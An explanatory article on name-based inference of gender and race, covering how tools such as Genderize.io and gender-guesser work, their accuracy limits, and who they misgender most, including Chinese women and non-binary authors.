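# Inferring gender, race and other social categories from names: accuracy, fairness audits and ethics

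## What it means to label people by their names

Name-based inference is the practice of assigning a person a gender, race or other social category from their name, sometimes combined with other data such as a home address. Social scientists use it on lists of authors, jurors or homeowners, companies use it on their members, and regulators use it on borrowers. They use software because the lists can run to millions of people. The practice is controversial, partly because some guesses are wrong and partly because nobody asks the people being labeled.

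A British study from August 2026 is typical of how researchers label people by their names. In 2021 the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment used to allocate about £2 billion a year to universities, collected thousands of case studies of research that had brought some benefit outside academia. Each case study names the staff who did the research but has no field for their gender. In *Gender and the Production of Research Impact*, Wagner, Rahal and Mills (2026) set out to count the women among them, so they wrote a script to infer gender from first names. The script strips titles and honours ("Prof", "Dame", "FRS"), skips initials and particles such as "van" or "de", and takes the first remaining word as the given name. It looks that name up in gender_guesser, a ready-made list of first names and their usual genders, and, if that gives no answer, in a second list for the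 United Kingdom. If a list has "mostly women" for a name, the script records "women". It labelled 16,446 of the 17,772 mentions of a researcher and marked the other 1,326 "unknown", some because the file gave only initials.

Women made up 38.16 per cent of the labelled mentions, compared with 33.63 per cent of the people who wrote the research outputs that universities submitted to the same assessment. The script labelled both in the same way, and this finding about science policy rests entirely on first names. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their categories cannot capture how the researchers themselves identify.

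If the researchers had answered a question about their gender, their answers would have been *self-reports*, the categories people give when asked. The script instead used a spreadsheet to produce *proxy labels*, which are derived from something correlated with the category, such as a name, and not from the person's own answer. A proxy label is one form of *ascribed identity*, the category that other people or machines assign to someone. People ascribe identities to each other constantly, usually at a glance and without noticing.

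### Why the field is empty, and who wants it filled

Often nobody has asked the people being labeled what their gender is. *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications* (2025) notes that most bibliographic databases hold no information on authors' gender, and uses first names instead. *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) does much the same with OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. It collects every version of an author's name in the index, labels each first name by gender, and gives the author the majority label.

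In other cases, the law limits the collection of demographic data. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted what lenders could record about applicants' demographics, to prevent deliberate discrimination. France, on principle, collects no racial statistics. Dong and Wang (2026) give both examples in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, and add that US agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service often cannot legally collect race or sex either. But without data on race, a lender cannot check whether its decisions disadvantage one racial group more than another.

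Even when an institution asks, people may not answer. LinkedIn invites its American members to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey, and about 6 per cent have done so. That is a small share, and the people who answered chose to do so, so they may differ from those who did not. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe an attempt at LinkedIn to correct for this statistically. The corrected estimates pointed in the right direction, but the team could not reliably get their size right, so it turned to estimates based on surname and place of residence. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) lists contradictory records as another reason for gaps in the data, alongside failure to ask and refusal to answer. It adds that the gaps can be larger in some groups than in others,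 in which case dropping the people without data changes the mix of those who remain.

Much of the demand for these labels comes from research that counts people by group and compares the groups. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2022) lists such studies of bias in juries, disparities in home ownership, the careers of US ambassadors and participation in Alaskan fisheries, as well as a large literature of this kind on who publishes and who gets cited in science.

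A second use is the fairness audit, which tests whether a system's decisions or errors differ between social groups. LinkedIn audits its ranking systems this way. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that Airbnb relies on proxies to look for discrimination among its users, and that the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation considered proxies in 2023 for cases where collecting the real data is not feasible.

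Audits lead to remedies. In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used inferred race to detect racial disparities in car loans, which led to regulation. Within a company, labels can affect remedies even more directly. An audit may compare several ways of correcting a model and recommend one, and different labels can change that recommendation. Mislabelling a borrower might therefore affect who gets compensation or which version of a model goes into service, whereas mislabelling an author slightly shifts a percentage.

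Dong and Wang use "prediction" for any guess, but reserve "imputation" for labels that serve only to describe groups or to prompt action on whole structures. They admit that the distinction is not strict. For example, a method that health researchers developed to study racial disparities works equally well for targeting advertisements at individuals.

### Why names carry social information

Names are linked to gender and race by the people who choose them, not by their sound or spelling. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) describes how some parents choose names that signal, knowingly or not, the child's gender, ethnicity, religion or class, while other parents avoid doing so and some people rename themselves later. Together, these choices create an imperfect "cultural consensus" about who usually has which name,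 and a tool that returns "woman" for a name reflects that consensus.

Societies put different information into names, and *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) surveys these customs. Nearly all European naming systems give different names to girls and boys. South Indian names often mark caste. Icelanders still take a last name from a parent, and it indicates gender, as in Gunnarsdóttir (Gunnar's daughter). Russian last names also indicate gender. *Gender differences in scientific careers* (2021) counts eight such countries and uses the last name there when the first name is inconclusive. The Chuukese people of Micronesia traditionally give every child a name that nobody else has. Such a name identifies a person perfectly, but a list of other people's names contains no information about it.

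The consensus on a name's gender also varies by country. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and usually a man's in Italy, where courts have ruled on whether girls can have it. When parents near Mantua registered a daughter as Andrea, the local court refused, reasoning that the name was distinctly male, was the third most common in Italy, and came from a Greek word for virility. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano reported that the judge ordered the French feminine Andrée instead. In another case, a court renamed a Tuscan girl Giulia, but Italy's highest court restored the name Andrea. According to Blitz Quotidiano, the judges held that the time had come to treat it as a neutral name, as many other countries do. A list of names from before that ruling would contain very few Italian girls called Andrea, so it would be a poor guide to the gender of girls given the name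 since.

The gender associated with a name can change over time. Leslie was mostly a man's name in the United States early in the twentieth century and mostly a woman's by the end of it. *Jane, John … Leslie?* (Blevins and Mullen, 2015) takes its title from this shift and uses it to argue that an analyst needs to know roughly when and where a person was born before inferring gender from their name. *Predicting Gender Using Historical Data*, the CRAN documentation for the software that grew out of that work, adds Madison, Hillary, Jordan and Monroe as names whose predominant gender has changed among American babies. The best guess for the same name may therefore differ between two researchers of different ages, but author lists seldom give ages.

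Some people do not want their names read this way, so they publish under initials or choose an androgynous name. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who had changed their name picked a gender-neutral one. Malcolm X chose his name to assert himself, while many Indigenous people in the United States, Canada and Australia had Western names forced on them. Chinese professionals often adopt a Western name for work. Immigrant parents weigh a name that keeps the family's identity against one that spares the child some discrimination, so a child's first name and surname can suggest different origins. Names are therefore likely to be least reliable as signals of social category for people who have moved, changed their name or resisted being labeled, and most reliable for those who kept a conventional name in the country where their parents gave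 it to them.

Gautam and colleagues draw on Weitman, who studied Israeli first names and argued in 1981 that conclusions drawn from names should concern the social groups that gave them, never the people who have them. The British study breaks this rule because it is about researchers rather than their parents, and nearly all the uses above break it too. To break it safely, an analyst needs some reason to think that the parents' choice still fits the adult, and that the list used to link names to categories fits the people being classified.

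*Reference data* are the records of names with known categories that a tool uses to guess the categories of other names. The *target population* is the people the tool is used to label. Van Buskirk and colleagues assembled reference data from 36 public sources, including US baby names, a database of Olympic athletes and Wikidata, with more than 500,000 different names from over 150 countries. This breadth helps with a name like Jan, which can appear to be female in American records alone but is more often male worldwide. But the people in these sources still differ from a specific target population, such as sociologists.

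Lockhart and colleagues think the population in the reference data almost never matches the population being labelled. One reason is that reference data include the category, while researchers infer it only for people whose data lack it. Another is that the share of people in each category varies between groups, even within one profession. Women make up 56 per cent of the American Sociological Association, 83 per cent of its section on sex and gender and 33 per cent of its section on mathematical sociology. Using the association's own membership list as reference data would probably still give too few women in the sex and gender section and too many in the mathematical sociology section. The categories themselves may also fail to correspond. Nonbinary people write papers, but US federal birth statistics contain no nonbinary babies, so a tool built on those statistics cannot label anyone nonbinary.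 "African American" is also of little use for describing people in Africa.

### Three things a label might mean

Even if a tool had ideal reference data, it could be unclear what the label "woman" meant when applied to an author. It might refer to how the author identifies, which only the author can settle. It might refer to how others perceive the author, which depends largely on who is looking and at what. Dong and Wang imagine a woman called Alex, whom a reader of her name might take for a man and whom anyone meeting her would take for a woman. Or it might refer to the sex or gender listed in some official record.

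For most people, gender identity, the gender others perceive and the gender marked on documents agree, but for Drew Hall they differ. Hall is an American doctoral student in botany and a plaintiff in a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) brought over US passports. According to the ACLU's *Amended Class Action Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Hall identifies as nonbinary, and officials who meet them perceive a feminine person. Hall's driver's licence has an F. Hall also asked for an F on their passport, but the State Department renewed it with an M in February 2025. A tool that can return only "man" or "woman" would be wrong about Hall's identity either way. "Woman" would match the licence and what officials perceive, and "man" would match the passport.

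Official records can therefore disagree about the same person. Another plaintiff, Ash Orr, had the reverse combination, male on his licence and female on his passport, and airport security accused him of using fake documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transgender Americans aim to block Trump's passport policy change* (2025). The meaning of a record can also change, as it did for an F on a passport between 2024 and 2026. The State Department used to let applicants choose the marker that matched the sex they lived as, or an X. It now issues passports with the sex assigned at birth, and the Supreme Court has allowed the government to enforce that policy since November 2025 while the lawsuit continues, according to the ACLU's *Orr v. Trump* page, which listed the case as back before the trial court in September 2026.

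Which of the three an analyst needs depends on the study. A recruiter who reads a CV without meeting the applicant can discriminate only on what the CV suggests, so an audit of CV screening needs the gender that recruiters infer from the name. At an interview, appearance matters more. To study the pay gap between women and men, Dong and Wang would use self-reported identity. For race, likewise, a study of police profiling needs the race that officers perceive, while public health statistics usually need the category that people choose for themselves. Name-based labels are easiest to justify when the decision-maker saw only the name, but even then somebody has to find out how such decision-makers read names.

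Studies often shift between different meanings of a gender label. Gautam and colleagues point to a well-known analysis of language processing research that used names both to count women among the authors, which concerns identity, and to compare citation rates by gender, which may depend on perception. The tools can introduce another shift. A list of American baby names records the sex that someone entered for a newborn, so a researcher who applies it to authors is using an official record about infants to guess the identity of adults.

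One response is to disclaim all three meanings. *International Migration in Academia and Citation Performance* (2021) labels more than a million author profiles, then states that the labels do not refer directly to anyone's sex or gender, whether assigned by others or chosen by the person. This is scrupulous, but it leaves the label meaning little more than "has a name that mostly women have" or "has a name that mostly men have". The study also uses the labels to measure gender ratios among researchers, which readers will take as facts about people. That reading assumes that names match people's gender closely enough for the purpose, which the disclaimer does not establish.

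## How a tool turns a first name into a gender

A gender tool looks up a first name in its reference data. The analyst makes most of the decisions that affect the result either before the lookup, when choosing what counts as the first name, or after it, when choosing what share of a name's records must belong to one gender before the name gets a label.

### Preparing the name

Lists of people seldom contain clean first names. The procedure in *Gender differences in scientific careers* removes the initials from "sonya f.p.", splits "michele luigi" into two names and extracts both "joe" and "yong" from "(joe) yong". When an author has several names, it tries them until one gives a gender. This causes no problem for Michele Luigi, since both are men's names in Italy, but Andrea Maria combines a man's name with a woman's. The tool described in PyPI's *gender-guesser with first names and full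 countries* uses the first part that has a gender, so it returns "male" for an Andrea Maria from Italy.

A tool can't infer gender from an initial alone, and analysts handle such cases differently. Cheong, Leins and Coghlan (2021), in *Computer Science Communities*, discarded every author whose first name was only an initial. Lockhart and colleagues used the middle name instead, unless that was an initial too. They would therefore classify J. Leslie Smith by the name Leslie, while Cheong and colleagues would exclude Smith from their data.

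Then the spelling has to match the records. According to its *API reference*, Genderize.io, a commercial service that many researchers use, looks for the name exactly as typed, then without accents ("José" becomes "Jose"), and then extracts what looks like a first name from a longer string. *Name-to-Gender Classification*, from its sister service Agify, describes a further fallback to *romanisation*, writing a name from another script in Latin letters. If the Greek name Δημήτρης is not in the records, the service tries "Dimitris".

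Romanisation loses little in the case of Dimitris, but it can remove signs of gender from other names. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the Chinese names 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine), which both become "Zhang Wei". If a database contains only the Latin letters, no later step can tell the two apart.

### What the lookup returns

The simplest kind of tool is a list compiled by hand. Gender-guesser, the free program that the British study of research impact tried first, uses a list by Jörg Michael. PyPI's *gender guesser* page gives the program's six possible answers: male, female, mostly male, mostly female, "andy" and unknown. "Andy" is short for androgynous and means the name is equally likely to belong to a man or a woman, as with Pauley. "Unknown" means the name is not on the list.

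Until 2016 the program returned "andy" for both unknown and androgynous names. This lost useful information, because more records might settle the gender of an unknown name but not of an androgynous one. Gender-guesser gives no numbers, so a user cannot see whether "mostly female" means 60 per cent or 90. Researchers still use it. *The Legibility Gap* (Wang, Cervantez and colleagues, 2026) applied it to authors cited in scientific papers.

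For each name, Genderize.io returns a gender, the share of its records for that name that have that gender (which it calls a probability), and the number of records. It classifies Peter as male with a probability of 1.0, based on 1,346,866 records, and Stewie as male with a probability of 0.94, based on only 592. If it has no data for a name, it returns an empty value. The company says only that it collects its data "from all over the web", so nobody outside can check who is in the data.

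The *gender* package for R, a statistical programming language, uses public records and takes account of age. Its main source for people born since 1930 is the US Social Security Administration's count of names by sex and year of birth. Blevins and Mullen use the name Sidney as an example. The records contain 974 boys and 93 girls called Sidney born in 1935, so a Sidney of that age has a 91 per cent chance of being male. Among Sidneys born in 2012, 61 per cent were girls. If the analyst has only a rough age, the package adds up the counts for a range of birth years.

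Another of their examples is a made-up list of six college newspaper editors named Madison, Morgan and Jan. Given their birth years, four of the six are probably men, but a list of current names might have classified all six as women. The package's default range of birth years is 1932 to 2012, however, and an analyst who forgets to change it groups together Sidneys born up to eighty years apart and loses the package's main advantage.

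### Combining 36 sources

Van Buskirk and colleagues wanted a free tool with worldwide data, which meant combining sources that sometimes disagree. A simple average would give any unreliable source as much weight as the others, and there is no answer key to check the sources against, because a name's gender is only what people in a culture agree it is. So they adapted Cultural Consensus Theory, which anthropologists devised in the 1980s to work out a culture's shared beliefs from the answers of individual informants. The method jointly estimates the consensus on each name and the "competence" of each source, which is the probability that the source reports the consensus correctly.

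The calculation begins by giving every source a competence of 0.9. It then takes each name and supposes that the consensus is "female". On that supposition, a source with competence *c* lists the name as female with probability *c* and as male with probability 1 − *c*. Multiplying these probabilities across the sources gives *F*, the probability of getting the listings that the sources actually contain. Supposing instead that the consensus is "male" gives a second product, *M*. If there is no prior reason to favour either, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the consensus is female:

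*z* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The next step re-estimates each source's competence as its average agreement with the consensus. A source scores *z* for each name it lists as female and 1 − *z* for each name it lists as male. The new competences give new values of *z*, and the two steps alternate until the values stop changing. Statisticians call this procedure expectation maximisation.

Suppose three sources, A, B and C, each list the same ten names and agree on eight of them. On the other two, A and B have "female" and C has "male". For a disputed name, *F* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and *M* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so *z* is 0.90. The competence of A and B then rises to 0.98 and that of C falls to 0.82. On the next pass, *z* for the disputed names rises to 0.998 because C now carries less weight.

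Any starting value above 0.5 would give the same result as 0.9. Below 0.5, the calculation would treat every source as wrong more often than right and reverse all the labels. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the sources make mistakes independently, so if one source had copied another, the same evidence would count twice.

The value *z* is the probability that the consensus on a name is "female", not the share of people with that name who are women. If 60 per cent of the people with some name were women in every one of the 36 sources, each source would list the name as female and *z* would be almost exactly 1. An analyst who wants the 60 per cent needs the average of the sources instead.

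The average is also good enough for labelling. Van Buskirk and colleagues found that it gave the same label as the consensus method for more than 99 per cent of people in their three test datasets, and their software now supplies the average. They see the consensus method mainly as a way to check whether a source is reliable before including it. Most of the benefit comes from having many sources, which raises *coverage*, the share of names for which a tool returns a usable label. On one dataset of academic authors, averaging all the sources raised coverage to 97 per cent of people, from 82 per cent with US baby names alone.

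### The limit on accuracy

Lockhart and colleagues use the name Leslie to illustrate the limits of all these tools. Suppose 77 per cent of the Leslies in the reference data are women. A tool that must assign one category will label every Leslie a woman. This is a *hard label*, which treats the most likely category as certain. Among 100 Leslies who resemble those in the data, the label will be right for about 77 and wrong for about 23.

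No other rule that uses only the name can make fewer errors. Labelling every Leslie a man would be wrong for 77 of them. Labelling 77 per cent of them women at random would be wrong for about 35, because it would mislabel some women as well as some men. A more complex model would do no better, since it would receive the same input for all 100 people and have no information to distinguish the 23 men. More records would make the 77 per cent estimate more precise but would not make any individual Leslie easier to label. Statisticians call this minimum error of 23 per cent the Bayes error rate.

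The lowest possible error rate for Leslie depends on which Leslies are in the records. In Van Buskirk's records, which cover many countries and decades, it is 42 per cent. It can also change if the tool uses other information, such as the year of birth. Blevins and Mullen report that 92 per cent of American Leslies born in 1900 were boys, 52 per cent of those born in 1950 were girls, and 96 per cent of those born in 2000 were girls. A tool that uses the year of birth therefore has a minimum error rate of 8 per cent for those born in 1900, 4 per cent for those born in 2000, and 48 per cent for those born in 1950, which is barely better than guessing at random.

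Most people have less ambiguous names than Leslie. In Van Buskirk's three test datasets, between 76 and 88 per cent of people had a well-recorded name whose bearers were at least 90 per cent male or at least 90 per cent female.

### Cut-offs and other settings

Most tools that calculate a probability turn it into a label at a cut-off of 50 per cent, so Leslie, with 77 women and 23 men, becomes "woman". At a cut-off of 90 per cent, Leslie becomes "unknown". Mihaljević and Santamaría, in *Telling the gender from a name*, describe the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of inaccuracy, mixing up women and men and failing to give a label. They think the right balance depends on the study. A strict cut-off avoids mislabelling the 23 men, but it also removes the 77 women from the data. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that the people removed are disproportionately from Asian countries.

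A high probability also means little if it comes from very few records. *Gender differences in scientific careers* accepts a label from Gender API, another paid service, if the probability is at least 90 per cent and there are at least three records. Yet if 77 per cent of Leslies are women, three picked at random would all be women 46 per cent of the time, and the name would be accepted as 100 per cent female.

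The country setting can reverse a label. In Agify's example, Kim is female with probability 0.70 worldwide, but male with probability 0.96 in Denmark. In gender-guesser, Jamie is "mostly female" by default and "mostly male" for Great Britain. Leaving the setting blank gives more weight to countries that supply more records, and the differences are large. Agify's *Our Data* lists 109 million records for the United States and 32 million for India, which has about four times as many people.

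The difficulty is finding out which country to enter. Author databases give the country where a person works, so a tool may check an Italian man called Andrea who works in Boston against American records and classify him as a woman. To avoid this, *Gender differences in scientific careers* treats a country as the author's origin only if it is both the country of their first publication and the one they publish from most often. Otherwise it looks up the name for every country on the author's record and returns "unknown" if the results conflict.

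Van Buskirk and colleagues used software to guess the origin of each person's full name, then looked up the first name in records from the matching countries. This made no significant difference in two of their datasets and made the gender labels worse in the third. The countries in this test were guesses, and using a country from a reliable record might give better results.

Merging "mostly female" with "female", as the British study did, has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. It keeps more people in the data, but under the default setting it also classifies every man called Jamie as a woman. Gender-guesser gives no figure for how large a majority "mostly" means, so the analyst cannot estimate how many such mistakes to expect.

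An analyst also has to decide what to do with names that are in none of the records. Most people with such names in Van Buskirk and colleagues' datasets were men, so a rule that labels them all "male" can be right up to 77.5 per cent of the time. But if 23 of 100 people with unlisted names were women, the rule would be 77 per cent accurate and still mislabel all 23 women. The researchers compared this rule with NamSor, a paid service that returned a label for every name in one of their datasets. NamSor did slightly worse than the rule in two datasets and slightly better in the third. Only the improvement was statistically significant, and only marginally. An analyst who pays to have these remaining names labelled may be getting little more than guesses.

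Many studies use several tools in turn, so different people's names can be classified by different tools. Cheong and colleagues ran every name through gender-guesser and sent only the unknown ones to Genderize.io. They reasoned that these names were probably not English and that Genderize.io had a good record with names from other cultures. Mihaljević and Santamaría also recommend starting with gender-guesser, because it seldom mixes up women and men. But they found that Genderize.io often mixed them up for Asian names, even when it reported high confidence. Sending the names that gender-guesser doesn't recognize to Genderize.io may therefore give the people with those names the least reliable labels.

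### People whom the records do not describe

Even a correct count of names can mislead if the records have a different ratio of women to men than the target population. Blevins and Mullen noticed that nearly 70 per cent of the Americans born in 1900 who appear in the Social Security records are female. They suspect this is because people who applied in the scheme's early years, after 1935, were approaching retirement age, and women tended to live longer. A name given equally to girls and boys would look about 70 per cent female in these records. Blevins and Mullen's package corrects for this by assuming equal numbers of each sex at birth, and Van Buskirk and colleagues give extra weight to whichever sex is underrepresented in a source.

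Assuming equal numbers of women and men is sensible for babies, but less so for engineers. Suppose 77 per cent of Leslies are women in a population that is half women, and an analyst wants to label the members of a profession that is 20 per cent women. If female Leslies join the profession at the same rate as other women, and male Leslies at the same rate as other men, it will have 15.4 women called Leslie (0.2 × 77) for every 18.4 men called Leslie (0.8 × 23). Only 46 per cent of its Leslies are then women, so labelling them all "woman" is wrong more often than it is right. The analyst could correct for this by entering the true share of women in the profession, but that share is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

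No setting lets a tool with only the labels "man" and "woman" classify non-binary people correctly. The best it can do for them is return "unknown". Gender-guesser's label "andy" does not solve this, because it describes a name that women and men share, not the person who has it. The R package *gender* has the same limit, and its GitHub documentation tells users not to apply it to individuals. Adding non-binary people to the reference data would not be enough, because a tool that gives each name a single label always picks the largest group. If 3 in every 100 Leslies were non-binary and most of the rest were women, the tool would still label all 100 as women.

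## Who is given the wrong gender, and how often

Name records show how many errors a tool must make on a name such as Leslie, but not how many it will make on a real list of people or which people it will mislabel. To find that out, researchers must ask the people on the list for their gender and compare the answers with the tool's labels. Lockhart and colleagues did this for academic authors and found a low overall error rate but very high rates for some groups.

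### Asking the authors

Lockhart and colleagues used Web of Science, an index of academic papers, to find people who had published in sociology, economics or communication journals between 2016 and 2020. They sent a two-minute survey to 139,882 email addresses, and 19,924 people (14 per cent) took part. Respondents could give their current gender as "man", "woman", "non-binary" or another description, and could say in a separate question whether they were transgender. Of the transgender respondents, 53 per cent were non-binary, and 36 per cent of the non-binary respondents were transgender.

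The researchers then ran the authors' published names through four tools: Genderize.io, the R packages *gender* and *predictrace*, and M3-Inference, a neural network built for social media profiles. They counted a label as an error if it differed from the person's own answer, and left out anyone for whom the tool returned "unknown". Their error rates therefore reflect *conditional accuracy*, the share of correct labels among the names a tool did label. A tool that returned "unknown" for every difficult name would score well on this measure.

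The *gender* package had the lowest error rate, 4.4 per cent, and Genderize.io's was 4.6 per cent. Lockhart and colleagues give details for Genderize.io because it is the most popular tool, but the others showed the same general pattern.

To *misgender* someone is to assign them the wrong gender or address them by it. Genderize.io misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men. Given the numbers of women and men in the survey, that is roughly 2 per cent of the men and between 6 and 7 per cent of the women. Among Chinese respondents, it misgendered 13 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women, compared with the 50 per cent of each expected from random guessing.

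Lockhart and colleagues repeated the analysis using only labels with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and the large differences between groups remained. A strict cut-off can't exclude a name that looks male in the reference data but belongs to many women in the target population.

The low response rate matters more for the overall error rate than for the rates for particular groups. The overall figure of 4.6 per cent would have been higher if more Chinese women had replied. The rate for Chinese women would change only if those who replied had more or less ambiguous names than those who didn't, which seems less likely. Lockhart and colleagues also consider the group rates more robust. The survey tested guesses of race as well, and those errors mostly affected other groups.

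### Non-binary and transgender authors

Genderize.io labels names only as male or female, so it misgendered all 139 non-binary respondents (the paper's charts show 150). They made up less than 1 per cent of the sample but accounted for about a sixth of the errors.

Genderize.io also misgendered 57 per cent of the transgender respondents, mostly because it has no third label. Of the transgender people it misgendered, 92 per cent were non-binary. There were 97 transgender respondents, so about 55 got a wrong label, and only four or five of them were not non-binary. The error rate among transgender respondents who were not non-binary was therefore about a tenth. That is about twice the overall error rate, but four or five people are too few for a firm estimate.

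*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) had a similar result with a more careful method. It combined name-based tools with human coders to label the gender of computer science faculty, then checked the labels against the genders 811 people had stated in a survey. The labels were right for 794 of them, or 98 per cent. The 17 errors included all 15 non-binary respondents.

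These errors can also distort comparisons that aren't about non-binary people, because non-binary people are more common in some groups than in others. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, 60 per cent of the misgendered respondents with disabilities were non-binary, as were 52 per cent of the misgendered gay respondents. This overlap does not fully explain the differences between groups. Even among cisgender respondents, whose gender matches the sex on their original birth record, Genderize.io misgendered those with disabilities 60 per cent more often than the rest, for reasons the researchers don't know.

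### Why Chinese women fare worst

Many of the errors on East Asian names come from romanisation. For example, 张伟, usually a man's name, and 张薇, usually a woman's, both become "Zhang Wei". The given names differ in tone, which Pinyin, the standard system for writing Mandarin in Latin letters, can mark with accents (Zhāng Wěi and Zhāng Wēi, respectively). English-language journals usually omit these accents, and Web of Science supplies names without them. Restoring the accents would separate this pair, but many other characters share both a sound and a tone.

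If most of the people named Wei in a tool's reference data are men, the tool will label every Wei a man and misgender every woman with that name. This could explain why Genderize.io misgendered Chinese women much more often than Chinese men. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) found signs that Genderize.io leans towards "male" for Chinese names. It also found that every tool, including language models, was right only 51 or 52 per cent of the time on the most ambiguous of these names, when the best possible score was about 55 per cent.

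Sebo (2022), in *How accurate are gender detection tools*, tested three tools on 20,000 given names in Pinyin, drawn from a Chinese database that lists each name's gender. NamSor gave a wrong label or none for 53 per cent of the names, Gender API for 65 per cent, and Wiki-Gendersort, a free tool, for 90 per cent. The test was harsher than most real uses because a name shared by women and men could appear twice, once as female and once as male, and a tool that labelled it would then be wrong once.

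Sebo therefore removed the shared names that were identifiable, which left 9,077. NamSor labelled 7,286 of these and got 29 per cent wrong. Labelling all 7,286 as male would have got 27 per cent wrong. NamSor's stated probabilities were almost the same whether it was right or wrong, averaging 78 per cent for correct labels and 76 per cent for wrong ones.

Publishing names in Chinese characters would help people called 薇, but not everyone. Two bilingual assistants checked 250 of Sebo's names and judged about half to be gender-neutral. VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring gender from first names*, cite research suggesting that characters once typical of women's names have become more neutral, and that the sounds that mark gender in Korean names have become less distinct. Even a tool that reads the original script might therefore do worse on younger people.

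### How far the problem extends

Wang and colleagues measured how often a tool returns any gender for names from different cultures. They took the names of 4.5 million scientists from SciSciNet, a database of researchers who published between 1940 and 2022. They used software called Ethnea to guess each name's cultural origin, then looked up the first names in gender-guesser. Counting "mostly female" and "mostly male" as a gender, it returned one for about 90 per cent of the Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but for only about 10 per cent of the Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. Three other sources of labels, including Genderize.io and the consensus data of Van Buskirk and colleagues, gave a similar pattern.

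This check measured coverage but could not measure how many labels were right, because SciSciNet does not contain the scientists' own statements of their gender. The 10 per cent figure does not mean that nine in ten Korean names are ambiguous, because many may be missing from gender-guesser's list. The list has about 45,000 names and had not been updated for a decade when *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) reviewed it.

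Names missing from the tools' records used to be a larger part of the problem. In *Inferring Gender from Names on the Web* (2016), Karimi, Wagner and colleagues tested several tools on 1,416 academics. Genderize.io was right for 98 per cent of those working in Italy, 44 per cent in Brazil, 28 per cent in China and 11 per cent in South Korea. These figures appear to include unlabelled names as failures. Brazilian first names usually signal gender clearly, so the low score for Brazil probably reflects gaps in the records. Karimi and colleagues also attribute the weak results outside the West to such gaps.

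Santamaría and Mihaljević tested five tools on 7,076 names and counted wrong labels separately from missing ones. Gender API did best overall. According to Sebo, it gave a wrong label or none for 2.8 per cent of the European names and 17.6 per cent of the Asian ones. NamSor did so for 2.7 and 34.6 per cent.

In November 2023, VanHelene and colleagues reran two of the tools on the 5,779 names from this test that had a known gender. Genderize.io's accuracy had risen from 80 per cent in the original test to 92.5 per cent, and Gender API's from 87 to 92.8 per cent. But accuracy still varied widely by country in the team's own data on 32,968 cancer trial authors. Both tools were right for more than 98 per cent of authors at German institutions and for less than 82 per cent of those in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan.

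Japanese names were an exception among the East Asian ones. Lockhart and colleagues also found that Genderize.io misgendered Japanese respondents much less often than Chinese, Vietnamese or Korean ones. This is probably because many Japanese names have an ending that still indicates gender when written in Latin letters, such as the "-ko" in Keiko. Spanish names also indicate gender, and Hispanic respondents had lower error rates than most. Lockhart and colleagues worry that these lower rates could make analysts overconfident, since the tools still misgender some Hispanic respondents.

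Romanisation merges many Chinese names into one spelling, but it can give a single Persian name several, such as Hossein, Hosein and Hussein. Bijary, Ebadpour and Tajbakhsh (2025), in *Agentic Username Suggestion and Multimodal Gender Detection in Online Platforms*, blame the lack of a standard system for writing Persian in Latin letters, and cite research showing that most Iranian academics appear in databases under two or more spellings. A tool that looks for an exact match will miss any spelling not in its records, even though the name's gender may be clear to a Persian speaker.

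Better data can reduce this problem, but not the merging of Chinese names. Bijary and colleagues compiled about 26,000 Persian names with their Latin spellings and usual genders. Their software finds the listed names that need the fewest letters inserted, deleted or replaced to match the one it receives, then picks the gender most of them have. This should catch unusual spellings, but it could also cause new errors, because a single letter can change a name's gender, as with Farid (a man's name) and Farida (a woman's).

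Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, checked 200 Persian names by hand and found that Genderize.io was right for 95 per cent and NamSor for 86 per cent. On English names, the two scored 98 and 97.5 per cent. The Persian names came from language models asked to name imaginary people, so they may well be more conventional than the names of real Iranians, in which case the true gap in accuracy between Persian and English names is wider.

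### Testing a tool before relying on it

Many studies test a tool against human guesses. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) asked people to judge the gender of about 400 names, found that its tool agreed with them 84 per cent of the time, and concluded that the tool was accurate and reliable. But the raters saw the same names as the tool and had probably learned the same associations. If both the tool and the raters classified a man called Andrea as a woman, the test would count that as a success.

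Researchers can label people more accurately by looking them up. For part of the data that Santamaría and Mihaljević used, coders searched university websites and other pages for pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". For another part, the coders looked at the first name and searched further only if it did not seem clear enough. VanHelene and colleagues' data also rely partly on automatic labels for typical names such as John and Rebecca. A test can hardly reveal a tool's errors on names that researchers labelled by the same method as the tool.

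Looking people up also fails most often for those whose names are hardest to label. VanHelene and colleagues left out the trial authors whose gender nobody had yet determined. Among authors with a known country, those in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan made up 46 per cent of the people left out but 3 per cent of the people tested. The researchers therefore describe their results as a likely best case. People who look someone up may still get their gender wrong. In the study of computer science faculty, coders correctly identified only 3 of the 15 non-binary people.

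The best standard is therefore self-report, unless the study is about perception, as in an audit of CV screening.

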